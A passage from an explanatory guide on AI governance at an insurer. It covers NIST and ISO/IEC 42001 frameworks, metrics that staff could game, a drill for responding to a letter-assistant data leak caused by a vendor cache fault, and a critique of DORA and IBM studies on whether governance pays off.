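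NIST added a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. It applies the framework to twelve risks, including invented content and leaks of personal data, and suggests actions for each. One is to check the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use. For the insurer, that means checking whether the customer's own policy contains the clause in the letter.

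NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), found no draft of a new version by April 2026. The deletions would hardly affect a check on clause numbers, but a firm that relies on the framework for its fairness tests should keep a copy of the current text.

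The insurer can use both documents without getting a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is better for finding a missing routine, while the NIST profile has more ideas about what to test in a generative system. A certificate makes more sense for a vendor whose business customers keep asking for one than for an insurer whose customers are households.

### Measures that pull against each other

Between audits, the head of the risk department needs a few numbers to track how well the programme is working. Any one of them can improve while the programme gets worse, so she should choose measures that help her spot when another is misleading.

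| Measure | How someone could game it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from request to decision | Approve everything, or start the clock only when the form is "complete" | How many low-tier uses a later reviewer moves up |
| Share of AI users with unapproved tools | Block the websites, so that staff use their phones | An anonymous staff survey |
| Reported incidents | Discourage reports, or call incidents "queries" | Errors in the audit sample |
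| Overdue reviews | Postpone the dates, or sign without looking | How many reviews changed something |
| Letters with gaps in their records | Fill empty fields with "unknown" | Twenty records checked against the claim files |

Suppose the median decision time falls from 30 days to five, while reported incidents rise from four a quarter to eleven. The committee may have become careless, or staff may be reporting more of the problems they find. If the insurer also added a "report a problem" button that quarter, and nine of the eleven reports concern small mistakes that staff caught themselves, the rise probably reflects more reporting, which is good news. The audit sample helps to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

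A survey can also show whether staff understand the rules. DORA's *The cost of ambiguity* recommends asking them how clear it is which AI tools they may use. (This DORA is Google's research programme on software teams, not the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.) The paper also suggests tracking page views and reading time for the policy. Those are weaker measures, because a confusing page takes longer to read and requiring staff to open the page increases views whether or not they read it.

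### After an incident

One Friday evening, the vendor updates the letter assistant. At 10:10 on Monday, a customer rings to say that her emailed letter about a broken window also describes another family's burglary. It gives their address and mentions that their alarm still doesn't work.

| When | Step | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:25 | Stop | The deputy head of claims switches off the assistant and holds all unsent letters |
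| 10:40 | Preserve records | IT suspends the 30-day deletion and copies the settings, logs and cache |
| From 11:00 | Find who is affected | Software compares 310 drafts with their claim files and finds nine containing another customer's details, six of them already sent |
| From 11:15 | Notify | A manager rings the burgled family; the data protection officer starts the report to the authority |
| Tuesday | Correct | Handlers send new letters and ask the recipients to delete the old ones |
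| The next two weeks | Change the control | IT adds a check, tests it and asks the head of claims to approve a restart |

The cause was a cache that the vendor had added in the update. When a request resembled an earlier one, the software reused part of the earlier draft without checking the claim number. On Monday, the vendor first suggested clearing the cache. That would have stopped the fault but destroyed the best evidence of whose details had gone where, so IT had to copy the cache first.

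The search has to compare whole passages as well as names, because a sentence about "the policyholder's broken alarm" doesn't name anyone. It also has to find both the customers whose details leaked and those who received the wrong letter and may have acted on it.

Under the GDPR, the insurer must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Counting from Monday's call, the deadline is Thursday morning. The insurer can report what it knows and add the rest later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete list. It must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A stranger now knows that one family's recently burgled house has no working alarm, so the insurer has good reason to ring that family before finishing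 the search. The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets shorter deadlines for major technology incidents. Nine letters probably don't count as a major incident, but the insurer should record why it decided that.

The new control checks that every name and address in a draft appears in the open claim file. IT tests the control by running two similar claims in a row and by giving it a draft that deliberately mixes their details. Every later vendor update must pass the same test before it goes live.

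ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the firm to look for similar faults elsewhere. At the insurer, for example, the complaints team might use a summarising tool from the same vendor, perhaps with the same cache. The firm must later review whether the correction worked. A busy department could easily skip both steps.

### Whether governance improves results

All this takes staff time, and the insurer's finance director may ask for evidence that it is worthwhile. She might find DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025), which reports 451% more AI adoption in organisations with acceptable-use policies than in those without.

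The survey behind this figure asked software professionals what percentage of their team's work AI had supported over the previous three months. The researchers used a statistical model to compare teams that hadn't adopted a clear policy with teams that had thoroughly integrated one. An increase of 451% means about 5.5 times as much. Since AI can't support more than 100% of a team's work, the figure is only possible if the share for teams without a policy was below about 18%. For example, it would fit if AI supported 10% of the work in teams without a policy and 55% in teams with one.

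Heavy use may have led to the policy instead of the other way round, as may also be true of the much smaller difference in ChatGPT use that Nirschl and colleagues found. In DORA's interviews, most participants weren't sure whether their organisation had a policy on using generative AI in development, so the survey may have measured whether people had noticed a policy rather than whether their organisation had one.

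Adoption also isn't a result in the finance director's sense. The same DORA guide estimates that a 25% increase in AI adoption goes with 2.1% higher productivity and 3.4% better code quality, but 7.2% lower stability in software releases. If policies increase adoption, they might also make releases less stable. DORA is also much less certain about the rules that most resemble the insurer's table. It reports "a lot of uncertainty" about how guidelines on privacy, security, and when and where to use AI affect adoption, and acknowledges they may reduce it for a while.

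DORA's next survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*). DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) lists a clear AI policy among seven practices "proven to amplify" AI's benefits. "Associated with" would be more accurate, because a larger survey measures a correlation more precisely but doesn't rule out other causes. Well-run firms, for example, may both write clearer policies and get more out of new tools. Google publishes the research and also sells AI tools to programmers.

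IBM's breach study seems closer to what the insurer wants to know, because it measures harm. The Ponemon Institute did the research, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. But firms with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger or hold more data, and the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records, as ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) explains.

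The study can't show whether governance prevents breaches, because every firm in it had a breach. Its most suggestive finding is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked access controls. About 60% of the whole sample hadn't applied such controls. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked them too. The gap between 92% and half is large, but people may judge their controls more harshly after those controls have failed.

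The changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The share of organisations without AI governance rose from 63% to 68%, but ComplexDiscovery shows that the share with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Ponemon also studies different organisations each year, so the figures don't track the same firms over time.

ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. IBM (2025) described the 34% as a share of only the organisations that already had a policy. If the 29% has the same base, only about 9% of all the breached organisations ran such audits in 2026.

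IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells products for managing identities and access, and its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) advises firms to secure the identities of their AI agents. The advice is sensible, and the insurer has already given its agent a separate account for much the same reason, but the report doesn't measure how much money securing agents' identities saves.

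*The enterprise guide to AI governance*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports a before-and-after comparison from one of IBM's own projects. In early 2024, IBM tried new standards for recording where datasets came from, and the time it took to clear data for training models fell by 58% for other companies' data and 62% for its own. IBM calls the standards "a meaningful contributing factor", so other changes probably helped. The project had no comparison group, IBM belongs to the alliance that wrote the standards, and faster clearance doesn't show that the decisions were right.

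Most firms couldn't produce better evidence. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Respondents reported faster work and better quality, but most of their organisations had no objective measures of either. Without such measures, a firm can't tell whether AI has helped, let alone what its policy added.

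There seems to be no published experiment that assigned AI governance to firms or teams at random, and no study that followed the same firms for several years before and after they introduced it. Few companies would let a researcher decide whether they have a policy, but a firm could introduce new rules to its teams in random order.

If the insurer gives half its teams its data table and training first, it can use its prompt filter to measure the effect. At the rates assumed earlier, the filter catches 180 restricted prompts a day across the firm, or about 1,800 in each half over 20 working days. If the rules reduced that by 10%, the trained half would have 1,620. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 180 if prompts were independent, but one handler with a backlog of injury claims could account for dozens, so the insurer should compare whole teams and may need a longer trial. It should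 also count uploads to unapproved chatbots, in case the trained teams have only moved their medical reports there.
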